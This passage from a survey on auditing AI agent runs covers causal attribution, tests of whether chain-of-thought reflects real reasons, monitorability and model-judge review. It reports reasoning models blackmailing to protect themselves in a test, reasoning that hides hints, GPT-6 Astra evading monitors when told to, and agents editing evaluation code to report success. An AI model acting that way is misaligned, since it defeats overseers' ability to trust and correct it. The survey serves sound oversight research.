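Leave-one-out scores higher overall, but only because it does better when the cause comes immediately before the behaviour. This was the case in 511 of the 1,349 runs, where leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first 92 per cent of the time and incremental attribution did so 45 per cent of the time. In the other 838 runs, they scored 30 and 32 per cent respectively. A rule that always picked the last component before the behaviour would score 37.9 per cent over all runs, slightly more than incremental attribution. The runs are also fairly short, averaging 7 to 22 components depending on the group, so a 40-step run would probably be harder.

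### Marked causes and measured causes

A labelled cause is a person's or a model's judgement about why the agent acted. Measuring a cause requires changing something and observing whether the behaviour changes. The label and the measurement can differ for good reasons. When an action served the task and its labelled cause lay further back, leave-one-out ranked that cause first in only 12 per cent of runs. The labelled cause of such an action is often the user's original request, and removing that request would change little if the agent had since restated it in its own words. A low score may therefore mean that the method failed, or that it measured something different from what the label describes.

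In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs and asked each model to name one step and a corrected action for it. They then tested whether the correction rescued the run, and counted how often each model chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often, on 87 per cent of the runs, but came eighth for rescuing runs. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and rescue was 0.43.

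The majority choice is only a stand-in for a human label. The rescue ranking was also noisy. Its reliability between two halves of the test was 0.47, and no two models differed significantly, so the correlation would have been modest in any case. Even so, an auditor can't assume that correcting the step most readers would blame will change the outcome.

### Three ways to change a run

An auditor can test a suspected cause by removing text, sampling an action again, or replaying part of the run. These tests hold different things constant.

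| Test | What stays the same | What the auditor measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove text from the context | All other text in the record | Change in the probability of the recorded action | The edited record may be one that could never have occurred |
| Draw the next action again | The whole context before that action | How often the model makes the same choice | A choice the model always makes looks as if it had no effect |
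| Restore the environment, change one step and let the agent continue | Earlier steps and the state of the outside world | Change in how often the run ends the same way | It needs an environment that can be restored, and many runs |

If the auditor deletes the note from step 6, the plan at step 20 still refers to a refundable ticket that nothing in the record explains. For this reason, Mahale draws a new action from the model instead of removing text. Removal can also understate a cause's effect when later text repeats it, as the plan repeats the note.

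*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) suggests other ways to edit a record: correcting an error, inserting one, replacing text with neutral text of the same length, or attributing the same words to a different source. It cites an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claim was moved from their own reasoning to a message from a user, tool or memory. To test whether the airline agent trusted its note because it had written it, an auditor could present the same words as a colleague's message.

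Edits to the record can also conflict with the outside world. If the auditor corrects the note only after the refund has gone out, the agent will read that £60 is refundable and then find a payment of £540 in the booking system.

### Drawing a step again

Shah's method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) goes back to one step, draws a new action from the unchanged model and lets the agent continue. Repeating this shows how often the bad outcome returns. But the agent also makes every later decision afresh, which can make an irrelevant step look like a cause. If the agent misreads the fare rule half the time, redrawing an irrelevant greeting at step 2 gives it another chance to read the rule at step 6, and wrong refunds fall to 50 per cent. Redrawing step 6 itself has the same effect. Mahale proves that in every run of a simple four-step model, an irrelevant step and the decisive one get the same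 score.

Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing the choice still changes the outcome. In the airline run that would be step 6, if the agent nearly always pays £540 once the note is wrong. Mahale instead looks for the step whose own choice made the most difference, and reuses the random numbers behind the original run's later choices. A redrawn greeting then has no effect, because the agent misreads the rule again. In the four-step model, the two methods identified different steps in 52 of 60 runs. An auditor therefore has to report which kind of step the test was designed to find.

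A step can score zero and still be harmful. In Mahale's model, the decisive step scored exactly zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out. More simply, if an agent misreads the fare rule every time, redrawing step 6 would never change the refund, even though the note determined it. The auditor should check how often the redrawn action differed from the original. If it never did, the auditor has to put in a corrected note to find out whether the step mattered.

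When a failure requires two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each seems fully responsible. Shah uses Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, to divide the responsibility between them. In an artificial model with two equally necessary mistakes, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. It has passed such tests, but they do not show how well it would work on a real agent.

### Replaying the environment

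Canale and Soulis built a simulated online shop whose state they can restore exactly. They replay the recorded actions up to the chosen step and check that every tool result matches the original. Then they replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. As a control, they repeat the procedure with the agent's original action. The effect of the change is

$$\text{success rate with the new action}-\text{success rate with the original action}$$

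The control matters because an agent may recover without help. When the original action was replayed at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded in 27.7 per cent of continuations, even though all of these runs had originally failed. When the replay started from the first irreversible action in each run, it succeeded in only 3.5 per cent. The chance of recovery depends on where the replay starts, so the control has to start at the same step as the replay it is compared with.

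*CausalFlow* (2026) shows what can go wrong without such a control. It tries several corrections written by a model and holds a step responsible if any of them rescues the run. If 27.7 per cent of continuations succeed anyway, at least one of five useless corrections will appear to work with probability

$$1-(1-0.277)^5\approx 0.80$$

In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. All five continuations succeeded with a corrected email, compared with one of five with the original. One model had suggested changing the refund at step 42 instead. None of the continuations with that change succeeded, while three of five controls did.

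Canale and Soulis note that correcting a step can rescue a run even if the error began earlier. The auditor therefore still needs the record to find the earliest error.

Restoring an environment is difficult because a snapshot can leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random, then continued from each one with a fixed script in place of a model. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 per cent of calls failed, and in 20 when 20 per cent failed. Comparing copies would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of each snapshot always matched one another. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 continuations matched the original.

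None of these differences changed a final grade, and nobody has measured how much they would affect an agent run by a model. Still, before changing anything, the auditor should restore an unedited state and compare what follows with the original run, since this check is simple to do.

Models served by another company add their own variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of the four pairs of answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs is a tiny sample, but an auditor of a closed model should plan to compare success rates over many runs rather than expect an exact replay.

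Live websites change as well. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reruns every recorded tool call, so the results show the environment at the time of the rerun. If the airline had since rewritten its fare rule, repeating the lookup would show the agent a different rule. Saved pages would preserve the old rule, but they can't provide results for a new search the agent makes after the change.

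Some actions can't be undone, and an auditor should not send more real refunds to find out why the agent sent the first one. Replaying the run therefore requires a test copy of the booking system and a simulated customer. Shah also uses imitation tools, and does not cover real tools that have side effects. Findings from such replays apply to the real agent only as far as the imitations behave like the originals.

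### How many runs a test needs

With only five continuations on each side, a gap as large as five successes to one would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Smaller effects need many more runs. Suppose the agent pays the right amount in 30 per cent of controls and 50 per cent of runs with a changed step. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm, meaning with the change and without it, is

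$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The constant 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.3 and 0.5, the result is

$$n=\frac{(1.358+0.570)^2}{0.04}\approx 93$$

Testing all 40 steps against one shared control takes 41 × 93, or about 3,800, runs. If each step has its own control, as the results from the simulated shop suggest it should, the total is 7,440 runs. If no step mattered, 40 tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce about two false alarms. Dividing the 5 per cent among the 40 tests reduces the risk of false alarms but raises the requirement to about 197 runs per arm.

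Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. If a correction raises the success rate from 5 to 60 per cent, about a dozen runs with the correction and a dozen without it are enough.

Pairing runs can also help. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which studies security agents, treats patterns in the records as hypotheses to test. It pairs each run that gets a helpful message with one that gets a placebo message in an environment with the same random seed. It then compares the outcomes using McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Suppose that out of 60 pairs, 15 succeed only with the helpful message and 3 only with the placebo. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1 per cent of the time. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if the shared seed makes the two outcomes in a pair more alike.

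### Screening with cheap attributions

An auditor can avoid most of these runs by scoring all 40 steps from the existing record and replaying only the most suspicious ones. Leave-one-out scoring needs about 40 evaluations of the recorded action and no new runs. If the auditor keeps five steps and gives each its own control, that takes 5 × 2 × 93 = 930 replays, one eighth of the full set.

The screen could drop the step that mattered. Incremental attribution gave the airline agent's note the highest score in the earlier table, but leave-one-out would give it a score close to zero because the plan repeats the note. Using both methods, and deleting repeated statements together, would catch more such cases.

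A step can also matter only because of what it led the agent to do next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a search agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One document identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. A reader given only that document could not answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

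They tested how common this is by deleting each document the agent had read and rerunning the rest of the search, for 1,000 questions and 23,322 document observations. They compared each deletion's effect on the search with how much the document helped a fresh reader who saw only that document and the question. The rank correlation was −0.026, so the two were practically unrelated. In 35.7 per cent of cases, the document did not help the fresh reader, but deleting it made the search worse.

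The agent was a small model with 7 billion parameters, limited to four searches per question. An attribution method that uses the agent's whole history might also do better than a reader without that history. An auditor can estimate how much a screening method misses by changing a few randomly chosen steps that the method ranked low and replaying them. If the outcome changes, the shortlist left out steps that affected it.

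## Checking whether the written reasoning was the real reason

Suppose the airline agent wrote "The ticket is refundable, so the customer gets the full fare back" just before it paid the £540. The sentence gives a reason for the payment and fits the note from step 6. But the agent might have paid the same amount without writing it, in which case the sentence did not cause the decision.

Written reasoning is in one respect better evidence than an attention map, because a model may be unable to do a hard task without it. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only when the model writes a token and then reads it as input. A long chain of calculations, each using the result of the last, therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude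 in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on sufficiently hard tasks a model must use its written reasoning as working memory. No single head's attention weights are necessary in this way, since other weights often give the same output.

Developers train models to produce written reasoning, but the training doesn't reward a correct account of the computation. When an ordinary model writes out its reasoning, that text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Reasoning models mostly earn rewards for the final result, so their reasoning only has to help them reach it. Korbak and colleagues also point out that their argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The model might write down the harmless part and do the rest internally.

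### Planted hints

To test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out real influences on its answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They then look at the cases where the hint changed the answer. If the reasoning in those cases never mentions the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer.

Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text that suggested a particular answer, and models shifted towards that answer without mentioning the suggestion in their reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues studied reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Some models in this line of research denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answer.

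Such a test is informative only if the hint had an effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) therefore keeps only the cases where the planted text changed the model's output at least 5 per cent of the time. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also corrects for answers that would have been the same without it. A monitor, which is a model judge that looks for signs of a particular behaviour, decides whether the reasoning attributes the answer to the hint. The score is

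$$\min\!\left(\frac{P(\text{monitor flags the hint}\mid\text{hint present, answer passes})}{R},\;1\right)$$

where $R$ is the smallest share of passing answers that the hint must account for. Suppose 20 per cent of answers pass the task's check without the hint and 80 per cent pass with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 passes, so $R$ is 0.75. If the monitor flags the hint in 60 per cent of those passes, the score is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8.

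*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model may have reasoned faithfully even if it doesn't mention a hint. A hint pointing to option B might lead the model to recall a true fact that favours B and argue from it. Every sentence of the reasoning could then have affected the answer, although none explains why the model thought of that fact. Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer, because a model can bring up a hint and reject it.

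In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint affects a model's reasoning when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and found 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

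The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30 per cent less often when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. An auditor may find no gap in the logic of such text, because the bias consists of many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. They chose cases where the hint worked and went unmentioned, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

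Comparing many pieces of reasoning can reveal such a bias. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had a small Qwen model decide whether to interview job candidates, changing only the name on each CV. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such tasks. But sentences that called a candidate overqualified pushed the decision towards "no", and an auditor can check whether these sentences appear more often with some names than others.

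### Cutting off or altering the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered models' written reasoning. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

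In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the planted mistake changed 24 to 20, the model's answer followed the altered text. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

The scores below summarise how often the answer changed, taking into account where in the reasoning the cut or mistake came. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

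| Test set | Reasoning cut off | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended heavily on its written reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science questions. Greater dependence did not necessarily mean a greater gain in accuracy. In LogiQA, for example, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

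A low score may mean only that the questions were easy. The model got 96 per cent of ARC Easy right without any reasoning, so removing the reasoning could hardly change its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which revisits the measure with other models, suggests the same explanation in its title. This may also bear on another result from Lanham and colleagues, that larger models mostly wrote less faithful reasoning. In the model family they tested, the 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than the smaller and larger models did.

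The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning helped for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. Both results apply to one model from 2023, and current models reason at much greater length.

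*LIFT* (2025) writes the truncation test as a formula. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and reasoning made up of sentences $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the score of sentence $i$ is

$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Suppose the probability of the £540 refund is 0.97 after the agent's full reasoning at step 38 and 0.90 without it. The first sentence then scores log(0.97/0.90), or about 0.07. The note and the plan had already made the refund likely, so the payment barely depended on what the agent wrote at step 38. The reasoning could still be right about why the agent paid, since the agent did treat the ticket as refundable. Lanham and colleagues likewise say that reasoning written after the conclusion was fixed isn't necessarily unfaithful.

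### Drawing a single sentence again

The truncation test, which forces the model to answer immediately after a given sentence, can miss a sentence that matters because of what it leads the model to write next. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. If the model has to answer right after sentence 13, it hasn't done the conversion yet, so the test doesn't detect the sentence's effect.

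Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from just before it. They discarded the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning, and compared the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid S_i\text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S_i\text{ kept})\,\big]$$

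$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time with the sentence and 40 per cent without it, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}\approx 0.38$$

They applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than sentences that did calculations, whereas the truncation test had ranked calculations highest. An earlier plan may make a calculation almost inevitable, so replacing the calculation changes little. The model solved these problems between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, so a sentence could change the outcome. The pattern may differ on tasks the model nearly always gets right.

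The test is expensive. The reasoning averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence comes to about 14,400 for one answer.

### Attention between sentences

Looking for important sentences takes less computation with attention weights. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights between every pair of sentences, then measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences. These tended to be sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or checked something. Disabling receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than disabling random heads did.

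The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly with its measured effect on later sentences (average rank correlation 0.22). Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that a sentence's position in the text distorts the comparison.

They therefore hid one sentence at a time from every head and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed only modestly with resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects. Hiding a sentence also puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. An auditor could use either measure, or AT2's calibrated scores, to choose which sentences to resample.

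### Stated reasons that barely affect the action

When an idea is removed from a model's reasoning, the model often repeats it later. Macar and colleagues therefore replace a sentence, check whether its content reappears, and replace it again if it does. They call the number of replacements needed to eliminate the content the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations where the content never returned.

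They used this on a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences disappeared after about one to four replacements and had importance scores between 0.001 and 0.003. In a choice between two outcomes, a score of 0.002 corresponds roughly to a shift from 50 to 53 per cent. Sentences that planned the blackmail took more replacements to remove and had larger effects.

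The comparison partly favours the plans, because a sentence that proposes to threaten someone by email is almost the action itself, and reasoning that never contains anything like it is unlikely to end in blackmail. The small effect of the survival sentences is harder to explain away, but it does not rule out a survival motive. A model could respond to the threat described in its prompt without relying on a written sentence about survival.

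The wording of a replacement also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, which were written by hand, copied from other reasoning, or sampled from the model at that point. Handwritten and copied sentences mostly had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, while some sampled sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. The difference was smaller immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the plan changed in 64.7 per cent of cases with handwritten text and 67.4 per cent with sampled text. The model seems to have returned to its original plan more often when the inserted text did not fit. Tests that insert artificial mistakes, like those of Lanham and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its reasoning.

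### What a monitor can still learn

These omissions support *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which disputes the assumption that written reasoning makes a model interpretable. The paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. If the reasoning can leave out what changed the answer, a doctor who relies on it could trust a recommendation for the wrong reason.

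Korbak and colleagues accept that the reasoning is incomplete but argue that it can still expose misbehaviour. They cite agents that wrote "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such sentences can give a monitor more information than the action alone. They also distinguish tasks that a model can't do without writing its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write it. The usual tests plant a hint that takes no effort to follow, so they provide little evidence about tasks that require written reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that unmentioned influences can cause some harm but would not support complex scheming.

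The two positions are more compatible than they first appear because they concern different kinds of behaviour. Misreading a fare rule takes little reasoning, so the agent may never write that reasoning down, but a fraud that requires dozens of calculations probably has to leave some trace in the text. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that every serious harm needs that much reasoning, and they say harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without it.

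They also expect that changes in training and model design could make written reasoning weaker evidence. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable would encourage it to write such reasoning even when it computed the answer another way. Training only the final answers to look good might have a similar effect, since the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answers. Some newer designs do more of their reasoning in internal vectors, which would remove the need to write it down.

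Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a behaviour from what the model writes or does. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses three kinds of test, taken from work by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. The first checks whether the reasoning reveals an outside influence, the second whether it contains the steps needed to solve a task, and the third whether it predicts a property of the final response. A common score multiplies the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) by its specificity (the share of other cases it does not flag). A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

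*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that takes fewer resources. A general language model grades whether a reader can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it includes the necessary steps (coverage). Neither grade shows that the reasoning caused the answer.

A good monitoring score doesn't show that the written reasoning was the real reason for an answer. Li, Ma and colleagues tested a monitor that distinguished answers changed by an authority's hint from unchanged ones (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026). A simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning may have added nothing to the monitor's score.

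A monitor can also misjudge reasoning that does reflect what the model used. When Li and colleagues altered a model's internal representation of having found a security flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is modest evidence that the model used what it wrote about. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models judged the reasoning poorly, even with the reference answer. Its grades matched the human ones in 42 per cent of cases, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched 53 per cent. Of 34 wrong analyses by three models, the jury recognised only 4 as wrong. An auditor who uses a monitor should therefore test it on cases with known answers and compare it with one that sees only the agent's actions.

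### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

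OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It still takes the trend seriously and calls for ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

Lower monitorability also makes some of the reassuring results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers the reasoning as well as the actions. If the flags in the simulation also depended on the reasoning, part of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) raises a related problem with its measure of how often the model thinks about being graded. The measure counts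 only what the model writes, so a lower count could mean that the model had fewer such thoughts or only that it wrote fewer of them down.

Outsiders have little basis for comparing developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 leading models from outside, which suggests a common comparison is possible.

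### Written reasoning in a run

A run gives the auditor more ways to check the reasoning, because each thought comes between a result and an action. If the airline agent writes that it has checked the booking, the record should contain a lookup. If it writes that £60 is refundable and then requests £540, the thought and the action contradict each other. Such checks can expose a false statement, but a thought can match the action and still be false. The agent's sentence about the refundable ticket, for example, is consistent with its payment but wrong about the rule.

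Missing reasoning can also be a clue, because agents often fail to mention evidence that they are wrong, as in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues labelled. The omission at step 14 is therefore a reason for the auditor to check the itinerary more closely.

A plan can also become outdated. Suppose the agent plans at step 20 to refund the customer, and at step 27 the customer asks for a voucher instead. If the agent still pays the refund, the plan may correctly explain why, even though it no longer fits the task. The auditor should compare the plan with everything the agent received after writing it, and test whether replacing the plan changes the payment.

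The results of planted-hint tests depend on how the hint reaches the model, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026). An auditor testing whether an agent admits to following instructions on web pages should therefore put the hint in a web page, not in the user's request.

The software around an agent may delete each step's reasoning before the next model call. A thought from step 6 can then influence step 38 only through the agent's notes, messages and actions. An auditor who tests step 38 with all the earlier thoughts in the context is testing a situation the agent never faced. The software can also replace old steps with a summary. "Refundable if the first flight hasn't left" might become "refundable", and the later payment would then depend on the shorter version, which an auditor could find only in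 the recorded prompts.

Testing every sentence is rarely practical. With 144 sentences per step and 100 continuations per sentence, a 40-step run would need 576,000 continuations. As with replays, the auditor has to screen the steps first. Each continuation can stop at the agent's next action, so the auditor can test whether a sentence affected that action without replaying the environment.

Some providers show only a summary of the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation, changes of direction and self-corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the agent wrote "I think this fare is refundable, but I should check the date" and the summary reads "Confirmed that the fare is refundable", the auditor loses the evidence that the agent had noticed the problem. Auditors can still check the summary against tool results and actions,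 but the truncation and resampling tests need the original text, because the model has to continue from the words it wrote.

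## Auditing many runs and many cooperating agents

An airline's refund agent might handle 10,000 cases a month. An auditor can replay steps or resample sentences for only a few of them, and reading every case to choose those few isn't realistic. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* collected 21,730 runs containing about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 125,000 hours to read them, or roughly 70 working years.

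### Sampling, searching and grading

According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for how thoroughly to test an agent. Developers rely on their own habits, such as reading a sample of runs, grouping similar requests or setting a tolerable failure rate.

Random sampling finds common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that a random sample of $n$ runs contains at least one case is

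$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 39 per cent in 50 runs and 95 per cent in 300. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in 3,211 failed runs by teams of agents. Samples of 50 runs contained every broad category of failure but only about 81 per cent of the 26 specific ones. Coverage of the specific categories reached 99 per cent only at 2,000 runs. Misread tool results, the fault in the airline run, were among the categories that took the most runs to appear.

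Text search is fast and exact when the auditor knows which words to look for, as with the content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found. But a search of the airline's records for "refundable" would return correct notes as well as wrong ones.

When a fault has no fixed wording, an auditor can write a rubric that describes the fault and how to recognise it, and have a model judge apply it to every record. The airline's rubric might cover any refund that is larger than the fare rule allows and that no member of staff approved. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used Docent, a tool for analysing agent records with a language model, on four of its nine benchmarks.

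Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the review has to establish. If the question is whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases may be enough. The auditor should then use a broad rubric that misses as few cases as possible, because people can easily dismiss the false alarms. An auditor who wants to know how often something happens also needs the judge's error rates.

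### Faults that success rates hid

Reviews of records have found scores that were too high or too low, and harmful actions that the scores did not reflect. Kirgis and colleagues collected many of these examples, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports some from its own runs.

| What the records showed | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Agents looked up a benchmark's answers online | Too high |
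| Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success | Too high |
| A test of software tasks had a scoring bug | 16 per cent too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| A test of reproducing research accepted too narrow a range of results | 17 per cent too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Agents booked flights with the wrong credit card | The success rate did not show what kind of harm had occurred |

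*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also used automated review to find that test data had leaked into one of its customer-service agents, and discarded that agent's results. On another benchmark, an instruction not to guess made Claude Opus 4.1 withhold correct answers it had already found.

Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-bench's airline tasks, which were also used in the rubric experiment described earlier. They concluded that faulty or ambiguous tasks had lowered the rate at which agents succeeded in all five attempts by nearly 50 per cent. All these examples show that a success rate can mislead, but not how often, because people report the cases they find.

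### How well judges agree with people

Several benchmarks have compared model judges with people. *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026) test agents that operate phones, *WorldBench* (2026) tests agents in several languages, and *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) grades how well an agent's goal, plan and actions fit together. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

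| Source | What the judge and the people graded | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *iPrefBench* | Whether the agent completed the task, 100 runs | 0.94 |
| *iOSWorld* | Phone runs divided among four people | At least 0.64 with each person |
| *WorldBench* | 400 items, with three different judges | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | Separate qualities of a run, development set | 0.64 to 0.86 |

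People also disagree with one another. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4 per cent of the time on whether a run had succeeded. Just over half of the 931 runs were successes, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. The tasks differ, but many of the judges' scores in the table are in the same range.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) compared the judge with human annotators on 100 runs by a travel agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge's scores differed from an annotator's by 0.52 on average, and the annotators' scores differed from the median of all three by 0.48. But the median of three scores is always one of those scores, so 0.48 understates how much the annotators disagreed. The judge's scores may have been as close to the annotators' scores as those were to one another.

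The direction of a judge's errors also affects the average pass rate. In *iOSWorld*, the judge disagreed with people 148 times. It was too lenient in 79 of those cases and too strict in 69, so the errors would largely cancel out in the average. All three judges in *WorldBench* were slightly lenient. A majority vote among them raised kappa to 0.84, but voting can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

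Judges may agree that a team of agents failed but disagree about why. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judges could disagree about the cause even when given the same inputs and the same definitions of failure.

In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using the same information as the judge. They didn't see the judge's verdicts, which might have influenced them. This is a fair test of the judge, but it can't reveal a fault that the shared information leaves out.

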